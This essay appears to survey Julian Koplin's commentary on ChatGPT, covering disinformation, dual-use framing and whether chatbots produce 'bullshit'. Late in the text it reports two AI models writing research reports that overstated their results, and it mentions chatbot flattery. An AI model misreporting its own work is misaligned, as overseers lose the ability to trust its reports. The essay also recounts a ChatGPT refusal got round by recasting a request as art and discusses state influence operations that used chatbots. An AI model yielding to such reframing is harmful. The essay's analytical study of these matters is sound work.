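# Julian Koplin's public commentary on ChatGPT and AI-written text

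## Who Julian Koplin is and what he has written about AI text

Julian Koplin is a bioethicist at Monash University in Melbourne who has written about AI text for general readers since 2019. He focuses on large language models, AI systems that can write because they are trained on a great deal of text to predict which words come next. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Koplin's popular articles discuss fake news, chatbots' confident mistakes, students who submit essays they did not write, and researchers who draft papers with AI.

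Commentary on AI text is a sideline for Koplin, who works mainly in bioethics. He completed a PhD in the subject at Monash in 2017, then became a research fellow in the Biomedical Ethics Research Group at Melbourne Law School and the Murdoch Children's Research Institute, according to the law school's page *Dr Julian Koplin*. He is now a lecturer at Monash University, which dates the Melbourne fellowship to 2018–2022 and lists his interests as human tissue, stem cells and the ethics of new technologies. His publications on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, are mostly about kidney sales, consent to genomic testing, human-animal chimeras (creatures that mix human and animal cells) and brain organoids (small structures grown from stem cells that model parts of the developing brain). Those that discuss AI usually concern its use in medicine, such as whether an AI should allocate donor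 livers or obtain a patient's consent before surgery. The main exception is "Dual-use implications of AI text generation", published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2023. It treats text generators as a dual-use technology, meaning one that has legitimate uses but that people can also use to cause serious harm.

Some of Koplin's concerns in bioethics recur in his writing on AI text. His work on chimeras and organoids raises the question of which unfamiliar things might have minds, and his first article on AI text ends on that question. He also distrusts arguments by analogy. In a 2020 paper on animal research, he argued that comparing a new practice with a familiar one can mislead, because people's intuitions about the familiar practice may already be distorted. He later declined to judge the ethics of AI-assisted research by whether it resembles plagiarism.

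### The popular pieces

Four articles for general readers make up the public commentary:

- **8 September 2019, *Pursuit*.** Koplin (2019), in *The very human language of AI*, wrote alone for the University of Melbourne's own site. He warned that language models would soon allow fake news on a new scale, and argued that people are bad at sensing which things have a mental life.
- **December 2022, Practical Ethics.** Koplin and Hatherley (2022), in *It has become possible to use cutting-edge AI language models to generate…*, wrote a guest post for this University of Oxford blog. Joshua Hatherley was also at Monash. Their main claim was that ChatGPT could already produce convincing high school and undergraduate essays, and they went on to survey other worries about such systems.
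- **22 February 2023, outlet not listed.** "Generative AI is Dangerous: But not for the reasons you might think" has three authors: Robert Sparrow, Koplin and Gene Flenady. Monash University records it among Koplin's press items without saying where it ran.
- **2024 or later, The Conversation.** Koplin wrote this one alone for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, and a New Zealand news site republished it as interest.co.nz's *AI-assisted writing is quietly booming in academic journals. Here's why that's OK*. He argued that journals should get better at catching errors from any source instead of banning AI text. The article cites preliminary data from 2024, so it cannot be older than that.

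The title of the February 2023 piece does not reveal what Koplin, Sparrow and Flenady thought the real danger was. Sparrow and Flenady, who both work at Monash, have since argued in a Tec de Monterrey webcast, *Questioning AI and the Future of Universities*, that generative AI produces "bullshit" with no regard for truth, and that students who use it to skip reading and writing may lose the ability to evaluate what they are told. Koplin has also used the word "bullshit" for this disregard for truth. But the webcast is weak evidence of what the three wrote together in 2023.

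### How a language model writes

In *Generative AI & Academic Research*, a set of slides for academics, Koplin used the unfinished sentence "I went out to walk my…" to explain how generative AI produces text. The next word might be "dog", "bicycle" or "toddler". During training, the system learns patterns from most of the text available online, which it uses to estimate how likely each candidate is. If it chooses "dog", it adds the word to the sentence and estimates the next word from the longer sentence, repeating this after every word. The text could go on to describe an uneventful walk or one on which it starts to rain.

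The model gives each word a probability based on all the words before it, P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁). Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage. Real systems work with fragments of words as well as whole words. Chatbots normally draw at random from the more likely candidates, so the same request can produce different answers. The prediction step doesn't check whether the resulting sentence is true, and this is the starting point for Koplin's complaint that chatbots give unreliable answers.

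Koplin's first article appeared in 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2, and shows what models could do then. They continued whatever text the user supplied. Koplin typed in lines about the clairvoyant Madame Sosostris from T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, and OpenAI's model continued in verse, calling her "the most dangerous woman in a nation". A model also produced citations of academic books, including a real one by the philosopher Peter Singer and an imaginary one in which the ethicist Julian Savulescu explains why a book should have four chapters. Koplin also got a newspaper-style attack on himself, headlined "Why Julian Koplin should resign as a philosopher", which mentioned a poster of Mao in his office. He paired other outputs with computer-generated faces on a website he called Humans of an Unreal City.

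Koplin concluded from these experiments that humans see minds in things that have none and overlook minds that may exist. He argued that text about childhood trauma or a loveless marriage gives a strong impression of a person behind it, even when a program with no feelings produced it, while people struggle to recognise intelligence in an octopus because its body and behaviour are so unlike their own. This is plausible, but his support for it in the article is his own reaction to outputs he selected, after hours of play, from a mixture he admits was often very strange. He did not test how other readers responded.

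GPT-3, a more capable system of the same kind, followed in 2020, though it still made some bizarre mistakes. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, belongs to the GPT-3 family, as Peters notes in *ChatGPT-4* (2023), but it went through a second stage of training. *On ChatGPT* (2023), a post on the history blog ACOUP, describes the sequence. A language model was first built from a body of text, reportedly about 570 gigabytes with nothing later than 2021. Human trainers then wrote prompts with suitable answers for the model to learn from. People also judged answers the model had generated, and further training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, pushed it towards the kind they preferred. Koplin's slides list the purposes of this last step as more consistent output, less obvious bias, and a tendency to turn down requests for sexual or dangerous content. OpenAI also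 added a chat window, so that a user could ask for an essay and then ask for changes.

The slides also call ChatGPT's output "arguably less interesting" than that of earlier models, and a small experiment in the 2022 post supports this. Koplin and Hatherley asked ChatGPT ten times for a short story beginning "The woman was a…". Eight of the ten openings described her as a force to be reckoned with, and the other two called her a force of nature. Stories about men were somewhat more varied, with loners, wanderers, botanists and fishermen. Koplin and Hatherley did not know why. Human feedback may have contributed, since trainers who mark down insulting portraits of women could push a model towards one safe compliment. There is nothing wrong with being formidable, but it is restrictive for a whole group to appear in only one role, and they worried that a filter for negative stereotypes would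 miss this sort of bias altogether. The experiment covered only ten stories about women, with no matching count for men, so it raises the question of bias but does little to settle it.

ChatGPT handled academic questions much better than earlier models had. Koplin and Hatherley asked it what luck egalitarianism is (roughly, the view that it is unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck) and how a luck egalitarian might respond to heavy investment in research on slowing ageing. A good answer has to connect two areas that textbooks rarely treat together. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had failed at questions of this type, and Koplin and Hatherley had expected ChatGPT to fail too. They said they would probably have given its answer a high grade.

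### The December 2022 post as a demonstration

The post, published under the names of two academics, opens with six paragraphs written by ChatGPT, with no initial disclosure. They discuss the ethics of using ChatGPT for undergraduate essays, including plagiarism, students who submit work they do not understand, shallow essays and the decline of critical thinking. A heading then states that an AI generated everything so far. Below it, a "we" who seem to be the authors explain that they gave ChatGPT a prompt, and caution that impressive-sounding text may not be accurate or valid. ChatGPT wrote this explanation too, and the next heading repeats the disclosure with the word "still" added. The human authors then take over, promise to flag any further machine text, and discuss malicious use, bad advice, bias, jobs and education.

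Koplin and Hatherley considered the two machine-written texts neither brilliant nor terrible, and thought they could not have told them from a competent undergraduate's work. They credited the first essay with finding all the main issues about student cheating. However, that essay says in one paragraph that language models can produce "high-quality text" and predicts in the next that their essays would be "lacking in substance".

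The example shows that, within about a month of its release, ChatGPT could write a passable short essay on a familiar ethical topic and take on the voice of the people who had asked for it. Any reader with an account could check this finding. The example doesn't show how often ChatGPT would do as well, because the authors chose the topic and published one result, without giving their prompts or saying how many attempts they made. They also knew which text ChatGPT had written when they judged it, so "we wouldn't be able to" is a guess about what would happen in a blind test, where markers would have to sort ChatGPT's essays from real students' essays. The assignment was also easy, since it called for a general discussion with no sources to cite and almost no facts to get wrong.

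Another teacher's experience that month fits the verdict. Love of All Wisdom's *On AI's creativity* (2023) describes how the teacher gave ChatGPT an essay assignment like those in the teacher's own classes and thought the result deserved a B or B-. This test was also informal, and the teacher again knew that ChatGPT had written the essay. The grade was reassuring in one respect, since it suggested that a good paper still needed a human. The reassurance lasted until the following July, when the teacher read with alarm about Maya Bodnick, a Harvard undergraduate who had asked her professors and teaching assistants to mark eight essays by the newer GPT-4.

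The linguist Rodriguez Louro (2026) used the reverse of this trick in *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?*, published in The Conversation in August 2026. She opened with a few lines of stock AI phrasing, asked whether they seemed machine-made, and then revealed that she had written them herself. In 2022 the surprise was that a machine could pass for a person, but by 2026 readers had a firm enough idea of AI prose for a person to imitate it. Both articles work only because style is weak evidence of who wrote something.

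Readers who quote the 2022 post could mistake ChatGPT's output for Koplin's opinions, because his name is at the top. ChatGPT produced the statements in the first two parts that it "is not capable of original thought", that a student who submits its work commits plagiarism, and that universities should not tolerate the practice. In places the human authors say something close. They write that ChatGPT knows nothing about the world, though they give their own reasons. On other points Koplin has taken the opposite view. In the article that interest.co.nz republished, he doubts that copying from a chatbot wrongs anyone in the way that copying from a person does, because a person loses credit for their ideas and it is debatable whether ChatGPT has any. In his slides, he includes idea generation, and even the production of arguments, among the good uses of AI in research.

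## Disinformation, fake reviews and displaced writers

Koplin's oldest worry about AI text is that it makes deception easier. People used to have to write disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread to deceive. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 around the 2016 US election that produced almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, including blogs, memes and online comments. A language model could draft the written part of a week's output in an afternoon.

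### From cheap text to false consensus

Koplin and Hatherley developed this worry in their December 2022 post. Language models can produce propaganda in bulk and are good at matching the tone of trusted genres, such as a *New York Times* report or a scientific article, so their fakes might convince more readers than fakes written by people. One actor can also use them to pose as many people. A company could post many differently worded glowing reviews of its own products and many bad reviews of a competitor's. A political group could fill social media with posts about a policy, so that readers overestimate how many people share its view. Koplin's 2023 paper on dual-use technology adds that this noise might drown out genuine comment.

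Disinformation campaigners have long had to rely on repetition, as in "CopyPasta" campaigns, where many accounts share one human-written message. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that such campaigns exploit the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a claim as truer when they have met it before. A language model can reword the message for every account, which makes the coordination harder to see. As early as 2020, *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* cited work by Adelani and colleagues, who used GPT-2 to write fake reviews to deceive online shoppers and found that language models of the time could not accurately detect them.

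Koplin and Hatherley thought such uses would harm personal autonomy and distort politics. People who cannot form an accurate picture of the world find it harder to act on their own values, even if nobody coerces them. Voters who rely on false stories make worse political decisions, and Koplin added in his 2023 paper that a steady supply of disinformation might breed cynicism and extremism. People could become cynical even if nobody believed the fakes. A peer reviewer pointed out that merely warning people about AI-generated news could make them distrust all news, and Koplin accepted this as a drawback of some remedies.

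Koplin had been more tentative in 2019. After generating the newspaper-style attack on himself, he suggested that enough such "news" might damage a person's reputation, then added, "Or so the theory goes." By 2022 he and Hatherley were puzzled that the alarm over GPT-2 had faded while the models had become much stronger, but they offered no explanation. Perhaps withholding models no longer seemed useful. OpenAI initially withheld its largest GPT-2 model, but two master's students at Brown University built and released a copy. Or perhaps the alarm faded because the feared misuse had not visibly arrived. Koplin's 2023 paper, most of which he wrote before ChatGPT, still described a window in which nobody had yet used the technology maliciously.

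### The two 2019 studies

The 2022 post supports its claim about convincing fakes with two 2019 studies, describing each in one sentence. Koplin's 2023 paper reports the same findings and identifies the studies.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain published one of them in *Foreign Affairs*, and Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots* reprints their article. They gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, had it write 20 continuations, and picked the three that seemed most convincing. In an online survey, 500 people read the two genuine paragraphs followed by either one of these continuations or the rest of the real story. Depending on the continuation, between 58% and 72% of those who read a synthetic version found it credible, compared with 83% for the original. About a quarter of the people who read the real story said they would share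 it, and a similar proportion said the same of the least credible fake.

Koplin and Hatherley summarised this by saying that readers were almost as likely to believe the AI articles as the real one. That is generous for a gap of 11 to 25 percentage points, especially when every fake began with real journalism. Kreps and McCain defended selecting the best texts by arguing that a propagandist would do the same. This is reasonable, but a person still had to read 20 drafts to get three good ones.

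The follow-up, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), supports Koplin's prediction that bigger models would close the credibility gap. A summary on the American Political Science Association's site reports that text from the medium and large versions of GPT-2 matched the *Times* story for credibility. But the paper also found that reading the text did little to change people's views on policy, which weakens the other half of Koplin's worry. His 2023 paper cites only the 2019 article.

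The other study concerned Grover, a model built to write and detect fake news. Grover writes an article to fit a given headline, date and publication. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) collected 100 articles in each of four categories: real news, propaganda from known propaganda sites, and Grover's version of each. Three paid raters scored every article. Grover's versions of real news scored lower than the originals, but its versions of propaganda scored higher, averaging 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness compared with 2.19 for the originals.

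The trustworthiness question was whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, so it measured style. The study is therefore good evidence for Koplin's point about imitating genres, but it does little to show that readers would believe the contents. Zellers and colleagues also found that a detector based on Grover could tell Grover's articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative. Koplin doubted that such tools would work as well on newer models. Both studies are now dated, because the systems they tested were already far behind the newest models when ChatGPT appeared.

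### Text generators as a dual-use technology

In a 2023 paper, Koplin looks to biology for guidance on how to respond to these risks. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile for pest control accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed even vaccinated mice. The same technique might help someone make vaccine-resistant smallpox. Koplin argues that, similarly, a system that can summarise, translate and help people draft can also produce fake news and fake public opinion. He takes "dual use" to cover culpable negligence as well as malice, so he includes careless uses such as publishing cheap, unchecked clickbait.

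Koplin argues that the size of a harm matters more than its mechanism, so AI text generation can count as dual-use even though fake news does a different kind of harm from smallpox. He considers serious damage to autonomy and democracy large enough to qualify, but accepts that the term would become useless if it covered every technology with a remote risk of misuse. His argument seems right, but it makes the classification depend on how much damage AI text does, and in 2023 he was mostly extrapolating from the credibility studies and from research on fake news in general.

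The main lesson Koplin takes from the life sciences is that people can intervene at many points before a dual-use technology does harm. Someone has to develop the technology, a malicious actor has to get hold of it, and that actor has to use it effectively. Koplin calls this sequence the dual-use pipeline. Debate about language models had concentrated on the middle of the pipeline, where a company decides whether to release a model. He thought this too narrow, since a rival can publish an equivalent. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, was still debating whether to publish his work on the nuclear chain reaction when a French team published a similar discovery.

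So Koplin also considered measures before and after a model's release. Funders could refuse to support the riskiest research, and ethics committees could review AI projects as they review medical ones. A panel of officials, computer scientists, security experts and ethicists could decide what to publish. Developers might even choose not to build more convincing models. After release, platforms could change how they circulate news, and schools could teach people to judge sources. He was cautious about codes of conduct, citing a controlled study in which technology professionals who had seen a professional code of ethics responded to ethical scenarios much as others did.

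He does not recommend any of these measures. The choice depends on how much scientific openness is worth and how cautious to be when nobody can estimate the odds, and he wants philosophers to help answer both questions. His firmest claim is that openness does not always outweigh other concerns. If scientists found an easy recipe for a pathogen as deadly as smallpox, and terrorists were likely to use it, publishing the recipe would be wrong.

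The comparison with biology has at least three weak points. First, a false story, unlike a virus, has no effect until someone reads it and takes it seriously. Second, a propagandist without a text generator can hire writers. Koplin concedes that fake news and astroturfing are old, so AI adds only the difference in cost and quality. Third, a biologist can sometimes withhold the dangerous details of a result and still publish something useful, but language models are useful and dangerous for the same reason, their fluency on any subject, so restricting them sacrifices more of the benefit. These differences least affect Koplin's advice to readers, since checking sources gives some protection whoever wrote the story.

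### Whether supply was the limit

The alarm that Koplin and Hatherley had found lacking returned within months of ChatGPT's release, when one commentator warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Simon, Altay and Mercier quoted that phrase in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) as an example of what they thought was wrong with the debate. They did not address Koplin, but their argument bears on his step from cheaply produced text to influential text.

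Simon and colleagues argued that demand limits the consumption of misinformation far more than supply does. The internet already holds more false stories than anyone could read, most of them free, yet the average user sees very few. Most are consumed by a small group of strong partisans and people with low trust in institutions, who already find what they want. More supply would matter only if it met an unmet demand. It also cannot create more attention, so a propagandist's main expense is reaching people. Better fakes would change little, because most people rarely see fakes of any quality. Simon and colleagues estimated that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it raised the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation.

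The 2024 elections fitted this view. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) found that the predicted large effects did not happen, which they attribute partly to mass persuasion being hard. They cite an eight-month experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable American voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements, with minimal effect. They also doubt that repetition works as well outside the laboratory, because the illusory truth effect disappears when people distrust the source.

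Persuasion experiments with newer models give more cause for concern. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by nearly 11. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. In one experiment, more than a third of the effect of conversation remained a month later.

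Two other results are relevant to Koplin's argument. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With extra training, a small model that anyone can download became as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. The second result supports his and Hatherley's doubt that safeguards in ChatGPT would be enough, since a propagandist can use a model without them. But personalisation added less than one point to persuasiveness, much as Simon and colleagues would expect.

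The advertising and chatbot experiments can both be right, because people give a chatbot conversation more attention than an advertisement. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and the average participant talked with the chatbot for nine minutes, while a voter scrolling past an advertisement gives it a few seconds. The chatbot experiments therefore show what AI can do once it has someone's attention, but not how a propagandist would get that attention. One way might be through chatbots that people already choose to consult, but that is a different danger from the flood of articles and posts that Koplin described.

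### What propagandists have done with it

The clearest evidence that AI increases the supply of disinformation comes from a propaganda site with ties to Russia. *Generative propaganda* compares the site's output before and after it adopted AI tools. With the tools, the site published more disinformation on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. So Koplin was right that the technology would let a propagandist write more without a loss of quality. These findings don't show whether more people read the site.

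OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* describes a user linked to the Russian network Rybar who generated seven tweets with one prompt. OpenAI found six of them online, on six different accounts. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. Six tweets are a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if reach depends on an account's existing audience.

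The same report gives an example of the safeguards problem. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider effort used thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models that its operators ran themselves, but it still took hundreds of staff.

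Operators have done better when they borrowed someone else's credibility. A Russian-linked user wrote articles for African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who apparently does not exist, and asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline, while the Facebook pages in the same operation had few followers. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had banned Russian accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts. Fortune (2026) contacted one author on the institute's list who did not know she was on it. Others on the list had died before the institute existed.

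The contrast is sharpest in the October 2026 cases, which Antoniuk (2026) described in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* for the news site The Record. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Russian operators in Latin America ran a fake research centre and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

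AI played a small part in the most successful Russian story. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report on one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses, but it helped the Iranians more. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians' writing an authenticity that got it into legitimate outlets, something such an operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier.

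These cases suggest that Koplin put the emphasis in the wrong place. Propagandists have gained more from imitating a trusted genre than from producing endless text, because an editor who accepts a fake article also supplies its readers. OpenAI's evidence is limited, however, because the company sees only the operations that use its products and that it catches, and some of the Russians took credit for events they had not caused. Simon and colleagues also warned that their evidence came mainly from rich democracies with strong media. Several of the 2026 campaigns targeted Africa and Latin America, where that evidence offers the least reassurance.

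### Writers and meaningful work

Koplin and Hatherley also worried about people who write for honest reasons. They noted that fears of automation used to centre on manual work, but language models threaten office jobs as well. They saw some good in automation because machines could take over dangerous or unpleasant work, provided society looked after those who lost their jobs. Society might have more reason to do so if professionals were also at risk. They considered writing different because many people enjoy it and spend years getting better at it, so an AI takeover of fiction and poetry would remove some good jobs along with the bad.

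Koplin and Hatherley gave no figures on writers' employment. Their two examples were an AI picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair and AI art that accompanied an article in *The Atlantic*, and they predicted similar disputes over writing. Employment figures could not settle their point, because a writer might keep a job and a salary but spend the day correcting machine drafts, and so lose the part of the work they thought worth protecting.

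The argument is strongest for novelists and poets. Much paid writing is closer to the drudgery people were happy to automate, and Koplin's 2023 paper lists product descriptions and job advertisements among the early uses of GPT-3. People can also still write for pleasure despite AI. Koplin has had ChatGPT-like systems write songs with chords, including one that proposes worshipping ducks, and then worked out how to sing along. But AI could take away the chance to make a living from writing, which matters a great deal to people who need the income to have time to write.

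## Whether chatbots produce bullshit

A chatbot can mislead people even when nobody is using it to spread disinformation. In their December 2022 post, Koplin and Hatherley explained this by calling language models bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. An honest speaker and a liar both attend to the facts, one to report them and the other to hide them. Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards them and says whatever suits some other purpose. Sarah Fisher's *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and only wants to seem sincere.

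The remark might happen to be true, so bullshit need not be false. It also differs from an honest mistake, because someone who misreads a timetable and sends a friend to the wrong platform was trying to tell the truth.

### From ignorance to bullshit

Koplin and Hatherley's argument has four steps:

1. Language models pick up the connections between words but do not understand the world.
2. Anyone who talks with no knowledge of the subject and no concern for the truth is bullshitting.
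3. Chatbots therefore cannot help bullshitting, even when an answer happens to be right.
4. Nobody should trust a bullshitter's advice.

They supported the first step with some very odd mistakes made by Delphi, a prototype from the Allen Institute for AI that imitates human moral judgements. Delphi got many cases right, but it also rated "exploiting a situation" as wrong and helping a co-worker as good when the workplace is Auschwitz. It rated animal experiments as wrong, then as good when the wording mentioned advancing scientific knowledge. Its verdicts seem to depend on the tone of the words ("exploiting" sounds bad, "helping" sounds good) rather than on what the person would be doing.

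Galactica, which Meta built to reason about science, got plain facts wrong. Koplin and Hatherley took their example from Janelle Shane's blog AI Weirdness, where the model completed a sentence about how many giraffes had flown on a lunar mission. It gave the number as 28, with 15 on the Moon and 13 on Mars, then changed the split to 17 and 11 in the next sentence. Both pairs add up to 28, but no giraffe has flown to the Moon or Mars.

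ChatGPT made fewer obvious mistakes. Koplin and Hatherley attributed this partly to OpenAI making it decline some requests, such as those for medical advice, but they didn't think the refusals were reliable. For example, ChatGPT refused to write a Christmas carol about the symptoms of schizophrenia, calling it insensitive, but agreed when they described the carol as an artistic project. They argued that a system that doesn't understand a subject also can't tell when to avoid discussing it. Koplin's later slides add the example of Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who used ChatGPT and then cited six nonexistent court cases.

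The argument has two gaps. The first is that ignorance is different from a lack of concern for truth. A tourist asked for directions in a strange town can admit to not knowing the way, or can guess and call it a guess. Frankfurt's remark that people produce bullshit when they have to talk about things they know nothing about helps to close this gap, because ChatGPT normally has to produce some answer. But then the charge depends partly on how readily a chatbot responds that it doesn't know, which its developers can change. The second gap is in the last step, because a source with no concern for truth could still be right nearly all the time.

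Koplin returned to the subject in a February 2023 article with Sparrow and Flenady on ABC Religion & Ethics, part of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's website (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025, *Bullshit universities*). The three argued that the outputs of systems like ChatGPT are bullshit in Frankfurt's precise sense, according to *Cut the bullshit* (Flenady and Sparrow, 2025).

### Hard and soft bullshit

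Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow published the best-known version of the argument 18 months after the Oxford post. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) define soft bullshit as speech or text that someone produces without concern for its truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is up to, as when the politician wants to seem sincere.

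Hicks and colleagues are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and they tentatively suggest that it may also produce the hard kind. Its developers designed it to sound as though it cares about the truth, so if a system can have intentions because of its design, ChatGPT may count as trying to mislead.

They also wanted to replace "hallucination", the usual word for chatbot errors, because they thought it would mislead policymakers and the public. They return to this point in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. A man who hallucinates a floating dagger is experiencing a rare failure of normally accurate eyesight. ChatGPT's errors are not failures of this kind, because it is built only to produce humanlike text. The most useful part of the argument is that the same process produces ChatGPT's true and false sentences, so readers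 can't expect the false ones to look different.

Koplin and Hatherley had not separated hard from soft bullshit. In his slides Koplin leans towards the hard kind, since he notes that bullshitters mainly want to appear a certain way and that language models "want" to appear to know what they are talking about. He put "want" in quotation marks, presumably because he doesn't believe that a language model wants anything. The soft version doesn't require a model to want anything, but it risks being trivial, because inanimate objects such as kettles have no concern for truth either.

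### Whether checking puts an end to it

Fisher points out that pebbles on a beach might happen to spell "hi" without greeting anyone. If a language model has no mind, perhaps it doesn't say anything either, and something that says nothing can't bullshit. Fisher still thinks the comparison with human bullshitters is broadly right, because people design chatbots to answer questions and users take the answers as information. So she offers a definition that doesn't mention attitudes. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it responds to a request for facts without first assessing whether its response is true.

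On this definition, models can bullshit but don't necessarily do so. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, though she had no reason to think this had happened. ChatGPT's account included a garden party in the summer of 1992, a crowd of photographers and a good-natured smile. Asked the same question a month later, it replied that there was no record of such an event. Fisher wondered whether ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but added that other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts.

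Developers can build a system that checks a draft answer against published sources before the user sees it, or that looks up a passage and passes it on. The system can also hand a calculation to other software, as ChatGPT could with a plug-in for the calculation engine Wolfram|Alpha. Fisher thinks that a model which does any of these things is no longer bullshitting, even if its source is poor or turns out to be wrong, just as people who repeat what they read in a bad newspaper are mistaken but not bullshitting.

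This is a good answer to the claim that chatbots "cannot help" bullshitting. The guardrails that Koplin and Hatherley tested with their carol only blocked certain topics, while Fisher's guardrails check an answer against something outside the model. Her definition is generous, though. Some of the methods she describes use other language models as checkers, and Koplin and Hatherley could reply that a checker which understands only words has no more concern for truth than the model it checks. That reply would be weaker if the checker were a calculator or a database.

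### Whether the label helps

Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, rejects the label altogether. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) argues that Frankfurt was making a moral point about people who put an ulterior motive ahead of the truth, and that indifference to truth without such a motive isn't bullshit. An actor reciting a script doesn't care whether the lines are true, but nobody would accuse the actor of bullshitting. Routledge thinks chatbots have no ulterior motive either.

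Routledge also denies that chatbots are indifferent to truth. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is the one that makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training data and later fine-tuning. A reader commented below the article that a compass becomes more erratic the closer it gets to the pole. This improves the analogy, because the most likely word is a less reliable guide to the truth on subjects people have written little about.

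The compass example is a strong objection to the idea that predicting words has nothing to do with truth, but the point about motives is weaker. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and Sparrow and Flenady argue that this pushes a model towards answers that convince its audience. A compass isn't designed to please its owner. Whether or not a chatbot has a mind, training it for approval gives it something closer to the politician's motive.

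Routledge's practical complaint is that calling every output bullshit doesn't help a student tell a sound explanation from an invented one. He suggests naming particular faults instead, with "botsplaining" for confident explanations that have no basis and "botlicking" for flattery. He is right about this, but the label can still be a reason to check answers, which is mostly how Koplin uses it. The slides that call AI output bullshit also recommend using AI for some research tasks, provided someone checks the result.

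### What the 2026 evidence adds

Koplin and Hatherley wrote that tools like ChatGPT "know literally nothing about the world we live in". By late 2026, AI systems had proved previously unproven mathematical theorems. Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, reported that about 45% of the mathematics papers OpenAI released that October came with proof code that a computer can check. A model can't have copied the solution to an open problem from its training text, because nobody had written one.

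Koplin and Hatherley could reply that mathematics is a special case. A proof depends on relations between symbols and can be checked without looking at the world, so their argument implies that a language model should do well at it. This reply is partly fair, since the proofs don't show that a model understands giraffes. But they do show that a system that learned from text can get hard questions right, and chatbots' advice looked so dangerous because they supposedly couldn't. The proofs also fit Fisher's account, since a proof checker accepts or rejects an argument regardless of how persuasive it sounds.

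Evidence from the same autumn supports the opposite view. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that humans had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models wrote reports that overstated their results.

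These models could run an experiment and see what happened, which gave them more contact with the world than ChatGPT had in 2022, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the reports. The reports look like the work of someone who cares more about making a good impression than about the facts, which is close to what Frankfurt described. Koplin had noticed something similar on a small scale, when ChatGPT drew bad pictures with typed characters but rated them highly. But a model might also overstate its results because it misread them, which would be honest error, or because it read them correctly and reported something else, which would be closer to lying. The reports alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

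Separating reliability from concern for truth makes it easier to reconcile the proofs and the reports. Reliability is how often a system is right, which varies with the model and the task. A machine has concern for truth if something in it makes its answers depend on the facts. Koplin implies this distinction in his slides. He warns that current limitations might soon disappear, and notes that in 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was at least 50 years away. But he also writes that language models "cannot help but produce bullshit". Both claims can be true only if a model could become accurate and still produce bullshit.

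Koplin's former co-authors Sparrow and Flenady accept that AI may be right most of the time, and that its record can then justify believing it. If an AI has only ever reported rain when it was raining, its report is evidence of rain. But this concession undermines the fourth step of the 2022 argument, because people have good reason to trust a source with an excellent record on the question at hand, regardless of what it cares about.

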